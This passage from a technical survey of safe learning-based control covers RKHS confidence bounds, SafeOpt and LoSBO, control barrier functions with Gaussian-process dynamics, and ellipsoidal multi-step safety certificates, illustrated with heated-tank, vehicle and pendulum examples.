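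Later bounds are tighter. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) proves that its bounds are always narrower than existing ones in the same setting. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) assumes bounded noise and finds the narrowest band by convex optimisation. In one test with high noise, the band had an average width of 20, against 1,090 for a Gaussian process bound. Doubling the assumed norm widened the band to 24 and the Gaussian process band to 2,158, so a user of the first method can overestimate the norm without widening the band much. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) reports the best combination of coverage and width on five of six data sets, but covering the test points does not show that the bounds hold for all inputs.

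### Replacing β with a constant

Many researchers prove safety with the formula for $\beta$ but run their experiments with a small constant instead. Fiedler and colleagues found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work, and to their knowledge every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used such a heuristic. SafeOpt is a widely used algorithm that tunes a system by trying only settings whose lower bound on performance exceeds a safety threshold. Their examples include work on safe exploration by Turchetta and colleagues and by Koller and colleagues.

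A constant factor voids the proof because the valid factor grows with the information in the data, and because no physical property of the system implies that 2 is enough. The operator can't find the right constant by trial and error, since each failed trial is an accident the filter is meant to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues accept that such constants have often worked on real machines, but object that using them is cautious tuning, without the theorem's guarantee.

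The test used 100 random functions of norm 10, with 10,000 data sets of 100 points for each. With $\beta = 2$, the band failed to contain the function in 27% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. Some of these failures are probably due to the design, because the data came from the interval between 0 and 1 but the test covered −2 to 2. Far from the data, the band returns to two prior standard deviations, while a function of norm 10 can deviate by up to ten. A real filter has the same problem whenever a planner proposes an action unlike those in its data.

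Even the correct formula requires a bound $B$ on the true function's RKHS norm, which is hard to obtain. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing an RKHS norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge, such as a motor's maximum torque or how fast a tank can heat up, into a number. The norm of a curve fitted to the data doesn't help, since it tends to be smaller than the true norm. For example, the true function can have a narrow spike between two readings that makes its norm very large but doesn't show up in the data.

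### Using a slope limit instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on two quantities that engineers do use. One is a Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest slope the function can have. The other is a hard limit $E$ on the size of the measurement error. For a tank that must stay below 80 °C, their rule certifies a new setting $a'$ from a reading $y$ at setting $a$ if

$$y + E + L\,|a' - a| \le 80 .$$

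Suppose the operator always starts from the same temperature. With a reading of 60 °C at setting 5, a sensor error of at most 0.5 °C and a slope of at most 6 °C per unit, the rule certifies everything up to setting 8.25, because the true temperature is at most 60.5 °C at setting 5 and can rise by at most 6 °C for each unit after that. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with probability $1 - \delta$.

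Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), still fits a Gaussian process, but only to choose which certified setting to try next. A badly chosen $\beta$ or kernel can therefore make it slow without making it unsafe. They compared it with SafeOpt on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function, and varied the way SafeOpt computed its bound:

| Basis of the safety check | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
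|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, slope limit | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Performance is the distance from the safety threshold to the best value found, as a share of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum. The results show that the user has little room for error in choosing $B$. A guess at a quarter of the true norm caused violations in 13% of runs on one function, although $\delta$ was 1%. A guess at twice the true norm was safe, but the algorithm could not start in two thirds of runs.

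LoSBO's result depends on a good value of the slope limit $L$, which the experimenters obtained by measuring the slope of the true function and adding 10%. No operator can do that, and setting $L$ too low is as dangerous as setting a norm bound too low. The experiments also used only functions with a single input. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it gets stuck in some cases.

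*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a summary for control engineers, suggests deriving the Lipschitz constant $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) counters that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. It instead computes a deliberate overestimate of the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data. Because the data cannot reveal a spike between readings, any such method must assume something about which functions are likely, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

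The reply is right about estimation from data, but Fiedler and colleagues are asking which number an engineer could know beforehand. The slope limit has a clear advantage there because it is the weaker assumption. With the squared exponential kernel, a norm bound $B$ implies that the slope is at most $Bs/\ell$, where $s$ is the prior standard deviation and $\ell$ the length-scale. A slope limit does not imply a useful norm bound, because a fine ripple can have a gentle slope and a huge norm. The debate has not changed the standard theory much, and Prajapat and colleagues in 2025 and Vignola and colleagues in 2026 still assume a known $B$.

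### Wrong kernels and learned length-scales

A known $B$ is useful only with the right kernel, because the norm depends on the kernel. The most important kernel setting is usually the length-scale. If it is longer than the true one, the modelled function is too smooth and the error band is too narrow. Fiedler and colleagues used a length-scale of 0.5 for functions whose true length-scale was 0.2. The band failed more often than it should for 6 of the 50 functions at $\delta = 0.01$, and for 13 at $\delta = 0.0001$. These failures appeared only when they generated the test functions with a method that produces sharper turns than the usual random sums of bumps. Finding no failures on random test functions is therefore weak evidence that a bound is safe.

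Choosing too short a length-scale is a milder error. The model expects a rougher function, but the space it generates still contains the true one. The true function's norm can grow, however, because building a wide bump out of narrow ones takes many of them. For example, a bump with length-scale 0.5 and norm 1 has a norm of about 1.36 under a kernel with length-scale 0.2. Fiedler and colleagues state that the bound holds without change, which therefore seems too strong. With one input, multiplying $B$ by the square root of the ratio of the length-scales, here 1.58, is enough to restore the guarantee.

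They also prove a bound that holds even when the kernel is wrong, as long as the kernel differs from the true one by no more than a known amount everywhere. This bound contained every function in the experiment where the ordinary bound had failed. But its average width was about 95, while a norm of 2 confines these functions to the range from −2 to 2 without any data. The bound shows that robustness is possible in principle, but in this experiment it was too wide to be of any use to a filter.

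In the 2024 experiments, Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a length-scale four times too long and saw violations in roughly a tenth of runs. (The paper gives 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst function, which can't both be right.) Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made hardly any difference when the length-scale was correct.

Most users choose the length-scale that makes the observed data most probable, and often update it as data arrive. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it requires a kernel chosen independently of the noise. In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues called the problem an important open question, and in 2024 they wrote that guarantees were emerging only slowly. Safe exploration may make the problem worse, because the first readings come from the small region already known to be safe, where the tank's response may be almost a straight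 line. Fitting a model to those readings would give a long length-scale and narrow error bounds at high settings, where the liquid may start to boil. An operator who has to guess is safer choosing a shorter length-scale than the data suggest, although progress will be slower.

The theory of acting on such bounds doesn't depend on Gaussian processes. Prajapat and colleagues note that their method accepts any model with a comparable error bound, though a neural ensemble would need to get that bound by other means. Conformal prediction doesn't need a kernel, but it derives its guarantees from trial runs, and they typically hold only after the fact.

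### Other kinds of noise, and systems that change

The formula for $\beta$ doesn't require Gaussian noise. It is enough that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that for some known $R$ and every real number $\nu$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\nu \varepsilon}\right] \le e^{R^2\nu^2/2} .$$

The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. Noise that averages zero and never exceeds $b$ in size qualifies with $R = b$. In the data-dependent formula, the square root is multiplied by $R$ divided by the model's assumed noise standard deviation. That assumed value need not be correct, but $R$ must not be too small. A sensor that occasionally produces extreme readings either needs a large $R$, which widens every interval, or has no valid $R$.

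Two papers relax this condition. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives inequalities for other kinds of noise and uses them in GP-UCB, which picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives an inequality that uses a running upper estimate of the noise variance, whereas the standard inequality of this type needs a limit fixed in advance. LoSBO's rule is stricter because it requires a hard limit $E$ on the noise, which Gaussian noise does not have. However, $E$ can vary with the setting or over time.

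None of these results covers dynamics that change. The bound holds "for all times" only if $f$ stays the same. If limescale builds up on the tank's heating element, old readings no longer describe the tank accurately, but the model still uses them and its standard deviation keeps shrinking. The filter's error bounds would therefore get narrower while its predictions got worse.

A slope-limit bound is easy to adjust for drift if the operator knows how fast the tank can drift. Suppose the response at any setting changes by at most 0.1 °C a day. A 30-day-old reading may then be off by another 3 °C, so the reading of 60 °C at setting 5 certifies settings only up to 7.75, where a fresh one reached 8.25. Settings eventually lose their certification unless the operator takes new readings. With a Gaussian process, the operator can treat time as an additional input, so that the variance grows again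 as the data age. But each new day then adds something to learn, so the information gain rises in proportion to running time. As a result, $\beta$ increases without limit while the standard deviation stops falling, and eventually the filter can allow nothing new. Discarding old data and restarting the bound avoids this, but each restart needs its own share of $\delta$, and the operator still has to assume a maximum rate of drift.

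## How is a single candidate action certified?

Checking one action takes a single line of arithmetic if the model's prediction is Gaussian. Suppose that under a proposed heater setting the model predicts the next temperature $x_{t+1}$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the limit is $x_{\max}$. Then

$$P\left[x_{t+1} \le x_{\max}\right] = \Phi\left(\frac{x_{\max} - m}{s}\right),$$

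where $\Phi(v)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most $v$. The chance constraint requires this probability to be at least $1-\delta$. Since $\Phi$ is an increasing function, that is the same as requiring

$$m + c_\delta\, s \le x_{\max}, \qquad c_\delta = \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

The filter adds a margin of $c_\delta$ standard deviations to the prediction and compares the sum with the limit. If the Gaussian is correct, the filter passes exactly those settings whose violation probability is at most $\delta$.

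For $\delta = 1\%$ the multiplier $c_\delta$ is 2.33. Consider two settings of the tank, whose limit is 80 °C:

| Setting | $m$ | $s$ | $m + 2.33s$ | Chance of exceeding 80 °C | $m + 3s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 °C | 1.5 °C | 79.5 °C | 0.4% | 80.5 °C |
| B | 77 °C | 1.5 °C | 80.5 °C | 2.3% | 81.5 °C |

Setting A passes and setting B fails, although both predictions are well under the limit. B would pass if more data brought its standard deviation below 1.29 °C. With a stricter multiplier of 3, A also fails, and the multipliers needed for the bound to hold for all inputs at all times are even larger.

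The tank's dynamics are deterministic, so $s$ is purely epistemic. The 2.3% for setting B is not a failure rate, because from the same starting temperature B would overheat the tank either every time or never. If the process also had random noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the total standard deviation would be $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1^2} = 1.8$ °C, and setting A would fail certification at 80.2 °C.

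This test limits only the next temperature. A useful certificate must also ensure that a safe action will be available at the next step.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns this long-term requirement into a condition on the current action. It is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is non-negative inside the region where the system must stay and negative outside it. For the tank, $h(x) = 80 - x$. The theory usually runs in continuous time and assumes dynamics of the form

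$$\dot{x} = f_0(x) + g(x)\,a .$$

The drift $f_0$ is how the state changes when the action is zero, and the input gain $g$ is how strongly the action affects that change. For the tank, the drift is mostly heat loss and the gain is the heater's strength. Both can depend on the state in complicated ways, but the action enters linearly, as it does in many vehicles and robots.

The barrier condition limits how fast $h$ may fall:

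$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is any strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Suppose the operator chooses $\alpha(h) = 0.1h$ per minute. At 60 °C, the tank may warm by up to 2 °C a minute, at 75 °C by 0.5 °C a minute, and at 80 °C not at all. The system may approach the boundary but has to slow down as it does so. If the condition always holds, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-0.1t}$, so a tank that starts below 80 °C stays below it.

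By the chain rule, $\dot{h}$ is the gradient of $h$ times the rate of change of the state, so the condition for a given action is

$$C(x, a) = \nabla h(x)^\top \left(f_0(x) + g(x)a\right) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0 .$$

A function $h$ qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state has at least one action that meets this condition. This rules out any region with states from which the system cannot avoid leaving the region. An $h$ for keeping a car in its lane must therefore account for the car's sideways speed as well as its distance from the lane's edge.

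Ordinary barrier functions can verify that a system stays within a set, but they do not directly yield a controller that keeps it there. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) extends them to yield such a controller, in the way that Sontag had extended Lyapunov functions, which certify stability. The result is a safety filter that takes a proposed action and picks the closest action with $C(x,a) \ge 0$. Because $C$ is linear in $a$, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough to run inside a control loop.

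### The test under learned dynamics

The filter needs $f_0$ and $g$, but both are unknown in this problem. Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics*, learn both from data while the system runs and require the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability. Several earlier methods they review allow for uncertainty only in the drift.

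Drift and gain are hard to learn separately because a sensor shows only the total rate of change. Suppose all the tank's readings come from settings near 4. A model that overestimates the heater's strength must then overestimate the heat loss too, or it would not fit the readings. The two errors largely cancel at settings near 4 but not at distant ones. To keep track of this, Khojasteh and colleagues put the unknowns into one matrix $F(x) = [f_0(x)\;\; g(x)]$ and write $\dot{x} = F(x)\bar{a}$, where $\bar{a}$ is the action with a 1 placed in front. They give all entries of $F$ a joint Gaussian process prior with covariance

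$$\mathrm{Cov}\left[F_{ij}(x), F_{i'j'}(x')\right] = A_{ii'}\,\left[B_0(x,x')\right]_{jj'} .$$

The matrix $A$ describes how errors in different state coordinates covary, and $B_0$ does the same for the drift and the gains. After $k$ readings, the posterior has the same form, with mean $M_k(x)$ and with $B_k(x,x')$ in place of $B_0$. (The main text of the 2019 paper has a plus sign in the formula for $B_k$, which would make uncertainty grow with data. The appendix has the correct minus sign.) Neither $M_k$ nor $B_k$ depends on the action, so the filter can compute them once in the current state and then check any number of candidates with little extra computation for each.

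The next step is to find the distribution of $C(x,a)$. The designer knows $h$, and the controller measures $x$, so $\nabla h(x)$ and $\alpha(h(x))$ are known numbers. The only uncertain part is $F(x)$, and it enters $C$ linearly. A linear combination of jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, so for a given action $C$ is Gaussian with

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \nabla h(x)^\top M_k(x)\,\bar{a} + \alpha(h(x)),$$

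$$\mathrm{Var}[C] = \left(\bar{a}^\top B_k(x,x)\,\bar{a}\right)\left(\nabla h(x)^\top A\, \nabla h(x)\right).$$

The first factor of the variance depends on the action and is small for actions like those in the data. The second factor depends on the direction of the boundary. For example, when a vehicle is alongside a wall, only uncertainty about its motion towards the wall adds to the variance.

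The test is then the one for the tank with the inequality reversed, since $C$ has to stay above a limit instead of below one:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] - c_\delta \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[C]} \ge \zeta .$$

The number $\zeta \ge 0$ is an extra margin, which matters once the controller holds an action for some time.

Suppose the tank is at 70 °C, so that $\alpha(h) = 1$ °C per minute. The model estimates the drift at −1.5 °C per minute with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the gain at 0.4 °C per minute for each unit of the setting with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the drift and gain equal their means, every setting up to 6.25 meets the barrier condition. With the two errors modelled as independent, the test with $\delta = 1\%$ and $\zeta = 0$ allows settings up to 4.5. With a correlation of −0.95, which might arise after many readings near setting 4, it allows settings up to 5.6. Learning drift and gain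 jointly can therefore certify actions that separate error bars would exclude, at the same permitted risk.

Among the actions that pass the test, the controller chooses the one that minimises an objective, such as the effort $a^\top Q a$, with $Q$ a matrix of weights, or the distance from a proposed action. Khojasteh and colleagues square both sides of the constraint and add the condition $\mathbb{E}[C] \ge \zeta$. A follow-up paper, *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020), points out that the squared problem may not be convex, and leaves the constraint unsquared. This permits the same actions but makes the problem a second-order cone program, which is convex and can be solved efficiently by standard solvers. When the required probability is 50%, the multiplier is zero and the program reduces to the ordinary filter applied to the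 model's mean.

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same test with a wider margin. It replaces the Gaussian quantile with the larger factor $\beta$, which makes the guarantee a coverage statement about one fixed system rather than a Bayesian statement. The margin also includes uncertainty in every direction, including parallel to the boundary, so it would be at least as wide as the Gaussian margin even with the same multiplier.

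Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, work in discrete time. They use a safety index $\phi$ that is positive for dangerous states, and they allow an action if

$$\phi(\mu(x,a)) + L_\phi\, \beta\, \sigma(x,a) < \max\{\phi(x) - \eta,\, 0\},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the model's prediction of the next state and its uncertainty. From a safe state, the next state must be safe too. From a state whose index is well above zero, the action must lower the index by at least $\eta$. The steepest slope of the index, $L_\phi$, converts an error in the predicted state into an error in the index. This is needed because over a whole step the index can be a curved function of the state, and a curved function of a Gaussian variable isn't Gaussian. For the tank, with $\phi(x) = x - 80$, the formula reduces to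 the original test of mean plus margin.

### How long a certified action lasts

The barrier condition applies at a single instant, but a digital controller holds each action for a while before computing the next. The state moves during that time, so an action that met the condition at the start may stop meeting it. Khojasteh and colleagues therefore require the margin $\zeta$ when they check the action and calculate how long that margin lasts.

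Their argument needs a limit on how fast the dynamics can vary. Suppose that under the held action, with probability at least $q$, the rate of change $\dot{x}$ varies by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the state. Starting from state $x_k$ with rate of change $\dot{x}_k$, the system can then have moved after a time $s$ by at most

$$\frac{\|\dot{x}_k\|}{L}\left(e^{Ls} - 1\right).$$

If $\chi$ is the largest size of $\nabla h$ along the way and $L_\alpha$ the steepest slope of $\alpha(h(x))$, the value of $C$ falls by at most $\chi L + L_\alpha$ times this distance. Setting the fall equal to $\zeta$ and solving for the time gives

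$$\tau = \frac{1}{L} \ln\left(1 + \frac{L\,\zeta}{(\chi L + L_\alpha)\,\|\dot{x}_k\|}\right).$$

If the action passes the test with probability $p$, then by the theorem the barrier condition holds until $\tau$ with probability $pq$. For $pq$ to be 99% when $q = 99.5\%$, $p$ must also be about 99.5%, which raises the multiplier from 2.33 to 2.57.

At 70 °C, setting 5 warms the tank by about 0.5 °C a minute. With $L = 0.05$ per minute and a margin $\zeta$ of 0.1 °C per minute, the setting remains certified for 1.3 minutes. Doubling the margin extends this to 2.5 minutes, but at the 99% multiplier it also lowers the highest setting that passes the test from 5.4 to 5.2, so an operator who wants to run close to the limit has to check more often.

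The proof of this theorem has a gap. It accounts for changes in $\dot{x}$ and in $\alpha(h(x))$ but not for changes in $\nabla h$, which turns as a vehicle moves around a round obstacle. The formula is correct for the tank, where $\nabla h$ is −1 everywhere. For a curved boundary it needs a further term, which shortens the permitted time. The follow-up repeats the formula, but it also contains a version that does not have this problem. There, Dhiman and colleagues shrink the region by requiring $h$ itself to be at least a buffer $\zeta_b$ at each check, and calculate how long the system needs to cross the buffer:

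$$\tau = \frac{1}{L} \ln\left(1 + \frac{L\,\zeta_b}{L_h\,\|\dot{x}_k\|}\right),$$

where $L_h$ is the steepest slope of $h$. With a buffer of 1 °C, the tank could go 1.9 minutes between checks at the same warming rate.

The value of $L$ is also a difficulty in practice. Dhiman and colleagues derived it from the Gaussian process for a simulated vehicle and compared it with an estimate from sampled functions. The two followed similar curves over time, but the derived value was a few orders of magnitude larger. A controller using the derived value would have to recompute its action far more often than the sampled dynamics seem to require.

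### Actions that work with a delay

In many systems, the action does not directly affect $\dot{h}$. A car's throttle changes its acceleration, which changes its speed, which changes its distance from a wall. If $h$ is that distance, the action first appears in the second derivative $\ddot{h}$, and the system is said to have relative degree two. The same is true of a tank whose heater first warms a heavy element, which then warms the liquid. In these systems, the condition $\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$ does not contain the action, so it cannot help in choosing one.

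Khojasteh and colleagues use an existing extension, the exponential control barrier function, which puts the condition on the derivative in which the action appears. For relative degree two it is

$$C^{(2)}(x,a) = \ddot{h} + k_2 \dot{h} + k_1 h \ge 0 .$$

With suitable constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, which depend partly on the starting state, this keeps $h$ non-negative. The faster the car is going, the farther from the wall it has to start braking.

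Uncertainty is harder to handle here. Computing $\ddot{h}$ means differentiating an expression that already contains the unknown drift and multiplying the result by the dynamics again, so $C^{(2)}$ contains products of Gaussian quantities and is not Gaussian. Its mean is still linear in the action and its variance quadratic, and for relative degree two Khojasteh and colleagues calculate both exactly. (For higher degrees they suggest estimating them by random sampling.) They then apply Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If $Y$ has mean $\mu_Y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Y$, then for any $\lambda > 0$

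$$P\left[Y \ge \mu_Y - \lambda\right] \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \lambda^2} .$$

The test therefore keeps its form, but its multiplier changes from the Gaussian quantile to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a required probability $p$. At 99% the multiplier is 9.95 instead of 2.33, and at 99.9% it is 31.6 instead of 3.09. Not knowing the shape of the distribution makes the test slightly stricter at modest confidence levels and much stricter at high ones. Many actions that are safe enough will fail this version of the test.

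### Simulations

Khojasteh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay out of the sector between 22.5° and 67.5° from its resting position. It started at 75°, so without control, gravity would have pulled it into the sector. The controller knew $h$, the form of the equations and the relative degree of two, but neither the drift nor the gain. At first, all the proposed inputs were random values between −20 and 20, to explore the dynamics, and the random share fell to 1% over 100 steps. The filter rejected negative inputs, which would have driven the pendulum into the sector, and allowed positive ones that pushed it away. The pendulum stayed outside the sector, and the learned dynamics came close to the true ones. The controller recomputed its action every 0.01 seconds, so the experiment didn't test the formula for $\tau$.

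Dhiman and colleagues repeated the pendulum experiment with the cone program and added a car-like vehicle that had to reach a goal past two round obstacles. In one comparison, the vehicle's wheelbase was 12 but the prior model used 1, so the model predicted turns twelve times as sharp as the vehicle could make. A filter that used only the mean prediction let the vehicle hit an obstacle. When the filter required the safety test to hold with 99% probability, the vehicle slowed down as the test approached its limit, then turned away and avoided the collision.

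The other comparison tested the value of learning. The true wheelbase was 1, the prior model's was 8, and both controllers required a 99% probability of safety. Without new data, the vehicle got stuck between the obstacles because the uncertainty was too large for the filter to certify driving through. A controller that updated its model every 40 steps got through. The margin had prevented a collision in the first comparison, but here it blocked a safe route until new data reduced the uncertainty.

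They also compared their factorised covariance with a more general one that has a separate parameter for every pair of entries in $F$. Over 30 repetitions on each system, the factorised model was much faster and about as accurate. Forcing either model to ignore correlations increased its median error, which supports learning drift and gain together.

These simulations show that the filter can work, but they don't test its stated 99% probability. That would require measuring how often violations occur over many runs with different unknown dynamics, which neither paper reports.

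### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem takes the barrier function $h$ as given. Khojasteh and colleagues argue that engineers usually know the kind of system they have and lack only its parameters, such as mass and friction. They leave finding $h$ and the relative degree to future work. Other researchers learn $h$ as well. *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to represent the boundary of the safe region instead of the dynamics. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains $h$ on examples of safe and unsafe states, which requires obtaining unsafe examples first.

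The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian process correctly describes the agent's uncertainty, that the state is measured exactly, and that the dynamics have no random disturbances. The guarantee therefore does not cover a gust of wind or a sudden inflow of warm liquid.

A more restrictive assumption is that some action passes the test whenever the controller needs one. The definition of a control barrier function ensures that every state has an action that is safe under the true dynamics. But the filter must certify an action using its present data, and if the standard deviation is large enough, there may be none it can certify. Capone and colleagues note that most methods of this kind simply assume that uncertainty is always small enough. The assumption is still common. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026), which enforces several barrier conditions at once, proves safety only under the assumption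 that its quadratic program has a solution throughout a neighbourhood of the safe region.

Zhao and colleagues instead derive conditions under which a certifiable action exists in every state. The system must always be able to increase the speed at which it moves away from danger, and the model needs data from a fine enough grid over the whole state space. Getting this data is practical with a simulator or an existing record of transitions, but not for an agent that has to gather its own data safely, because the grid includes dangerous states.

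The certificate covers one interval at a time, and extending it to a whole run with the union bound requires a much smaller risk per interval. A controller that recomputes every 0.01 seconds issues 1,000 certificates in ten seconds, so a total risk of 1% leaves 0.001% for each. Meeting that limit means multiplying the standard deviation by 4.3 in the Gaussian case and by 316 with Cantelli's inequality. Dhiman and colleagues state one of their results as a guarantee that the whole trajectory stays safe with the chosen probability, but the constraint behind it limits the risk only at each instant.

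The actual risk is probably much lower, because the model's errors at successive checks are correlated. The system can also break the barrier condition without leaving the safe region. A tank at 70 °C that breaks it is warming by more than 1 °C a minute but still has 10 °C to spare, which leaves time to reduce the heat at a later check. To put a number on the risk over the whole run, a designer has to analyse the trajectory as a whole.

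## How does a check account for what happens after the action?

A car is travelling at 30 m/s in the middle of its lane, 50 m behind a stationary lorry. A tenth of a second from now it will be 47 m behind the lorry and still in its lane, so it would pass a check of the next state alone. But its brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second, so it needs 56 m to stop. Unless it can swerve, it will hit the lorry even if the driver brakes immediately.

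The usual remedy is to certify a candidate action only as the first step of a plan of $T$ actions. The plan must bring the system into the safe set, where the backup controller can take over, without breaking a constraint on the way. If the car were 70 m behind the lorry, the driver could hold the speed for another tenth of a second, because braking hard after that would still stop the car with about 11 m to spare. A state is recoverable if such a plan exists from it. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that a certificate for a single action needs a commitment about later actions, and the plan provides one. The plan also lets the system operate outside the safe set, as long as it can get back within $T$ steps.

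With a learned model, the plan has to work under all plausible dynamics, which means predicting the range of possible states several steps ahead.

### Why predicting several steps is hard

The first step is easy because the agent knows its current state, and a Gaussian process then gives a mean and a standard deviation for the next one. For the second step, the model needs that next state as an input but has only a distribution for it. The prediction becomes an average over possible inputs,

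$$p(x_{t+2}) = \int p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\, p(x_{t+1})\, dx_{t+1} .$$

Even if $p(x_{t+1})$ is Gaussian, $p(x_{t+2})$ generally isn't, because the model's mean and variance are nonlinear functions of the input. The integral for $p(x_{t+2})$ has no closed form, and the third step has to start from its result.

The errors at different steps are also correlated, because one unknown function produces them all. Suppose the model's estimate of how much the tank warms per step has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the errors were independent, the prediction ten steps ahead would have a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.6 °C. If the error is the same at every step, the standard deviation is 5 °C, about three times as large.

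### Enclosing all plausible trajectories

Koller and colleagues avoid both problems by predicting sets instead of distributions. For each future step they compute an ellipsoid that contains every state the system could be in, if the model's error bounds hold. Correlation between steps does not invalidate this guarantee, because the error bounds hold for all steps at once and the method never multiplies per-step probabilities.

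Write the dynamics as $f = \hat f + e$, where $\hat f$ is the known prior model and $e$ is the unknown error, for which the Gaussian process gives a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The ellipsoid at step $t$ has a centre $c_t$ and a shape matrix $Q_t$:

$$\mathcal{R}_t = \left\{x : (x - c_t)^\top Q_t^{-1} (x - c_t) \le 1\right\}.$$

The first ellipsoid is a single point, the current state. To compute the next ellipsoid under an action $a_t$, Koller and colleagues approximate the dynamics linearly around $\bar z = (c_t, a_t)$. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so applying this approximation to the ellipsoid adds no further error. The new centre is $\hat f(\bar z) + \mu(\bar z)$ and the new shape matrix is $A Q_t A^\top$, where $A$ contains the slopes of the prior model with respect to the state.

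The approximation is wrong by some amount, which they bound. If $r$ is the distance from the centre of the ellipsoid to its farthest point, the error in state coordinate $j$ is at most

$$d_j = \beta\,\sigma_j(\bar z) + L_e\, r + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\nabla \hat f, j}\, r^2 .$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty at the centre. The second covers the change in the unknown error between the centre and the edge, where $L_e$ is the error's steepest possible slope. The third covers the curvature of the prior model, where $L_{\nabla \hat f, j}$ limits how fast the model's slope changes. At the first planned step, $r$ is zero, so only the model's uncertainty remains.

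These errors form a box, which the method encloses in an ellipsoid and adds to the linear prediction. The sum of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid, but for shape matrices $Q$ and $Q'$ and any $\lambda > 0$, an ellipsoid with shape matrix

$$(1 + \lambda^{-1})\,Q + (1 + \lambda)\,Q'$$

contains it. Koller and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that makes the trace of this matrix smallest. The result is a little too large, and it becomes the input to the next step.

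Checking a constraint is then simple. If the constraint is $v^\top x \le b$, the whole ellipsoid meets it exactly when

$$v^\top c_t + \sqrt{v^\top Q_t\, v} \le b .$$

Each ellipsoid is a prediction plus a margin, as in the test for a single action. The planner searches for $T$ actions that keep every ellipsoid within the constraints and the last ellipsoid, $\mathcal{R}_T$, inside the safe set.

### Why a safe action always remains

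A planner that finds such a plan now might not find one at the next step. Control engineers call a planning problem recursively feasible if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Koller and colleagues cannot prove this for their problem, partly because the dynamics are nonlinear and partly because their backup controller may let the system leave the safe set temporarily, as long as the system stays within its constraints.

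The agent keeps its old plan until it finds a new one. It starts in the safe set with a stored plan containing only the backup controller. At each step, it looks for a new plan. If it finds one, it stores that plan and applies its first action. Otherwise, it applies the next action of the stored plan, and when that plan runs out, the backup controller takes over.

The proof that this is safe goes by induction. Suppose the agent has a valid plan at some step and applies its first action. If the error bounds hold, the true next state lies in $\mathcal{R}_1$. The planner has already checked the rest of the plan for every state in $\mathcal{R}_1$, so the rest still leads to the safe set. The agent therefore has a valid plan at the next step too, even if it fails to find a new one because the planner ran out of time or no solution exists.

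The system is therefore $\delta$-safe, since the argument can fail only if the error bounds do. The proof also assumes the agent knows its current state exactly when it plans. If the measurement were noisy, the first ellipsoid would have to cover every state the system might be in now.

A plan for getting back to safety can be much shorter than a plan for doing the task well. Koller and colleagues give the example of a racing driver, who needs to look past a corner to judge how fast to enter it but can plan an emergency stop over a much shorter time. Their agent makes a long plan for performance, using approximate predictions, and a short plan for safety, using the ellipsoids. Both plans start with the same action.

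They tested this in 2019 on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole while moving along a rail from position −2 to 2.6, without passing the end of the rail at 3.0. The baseline used chance constraints on approximate predictions and had no return plan. The other agent had a return plan of two steps. Each setting had eight learning episodes and six repetitions, and the costs are for successful runs in the final episode:

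| Steps in performance plan | Failures without return plan | Failures with return plan | Cost without return plan | Cost with return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
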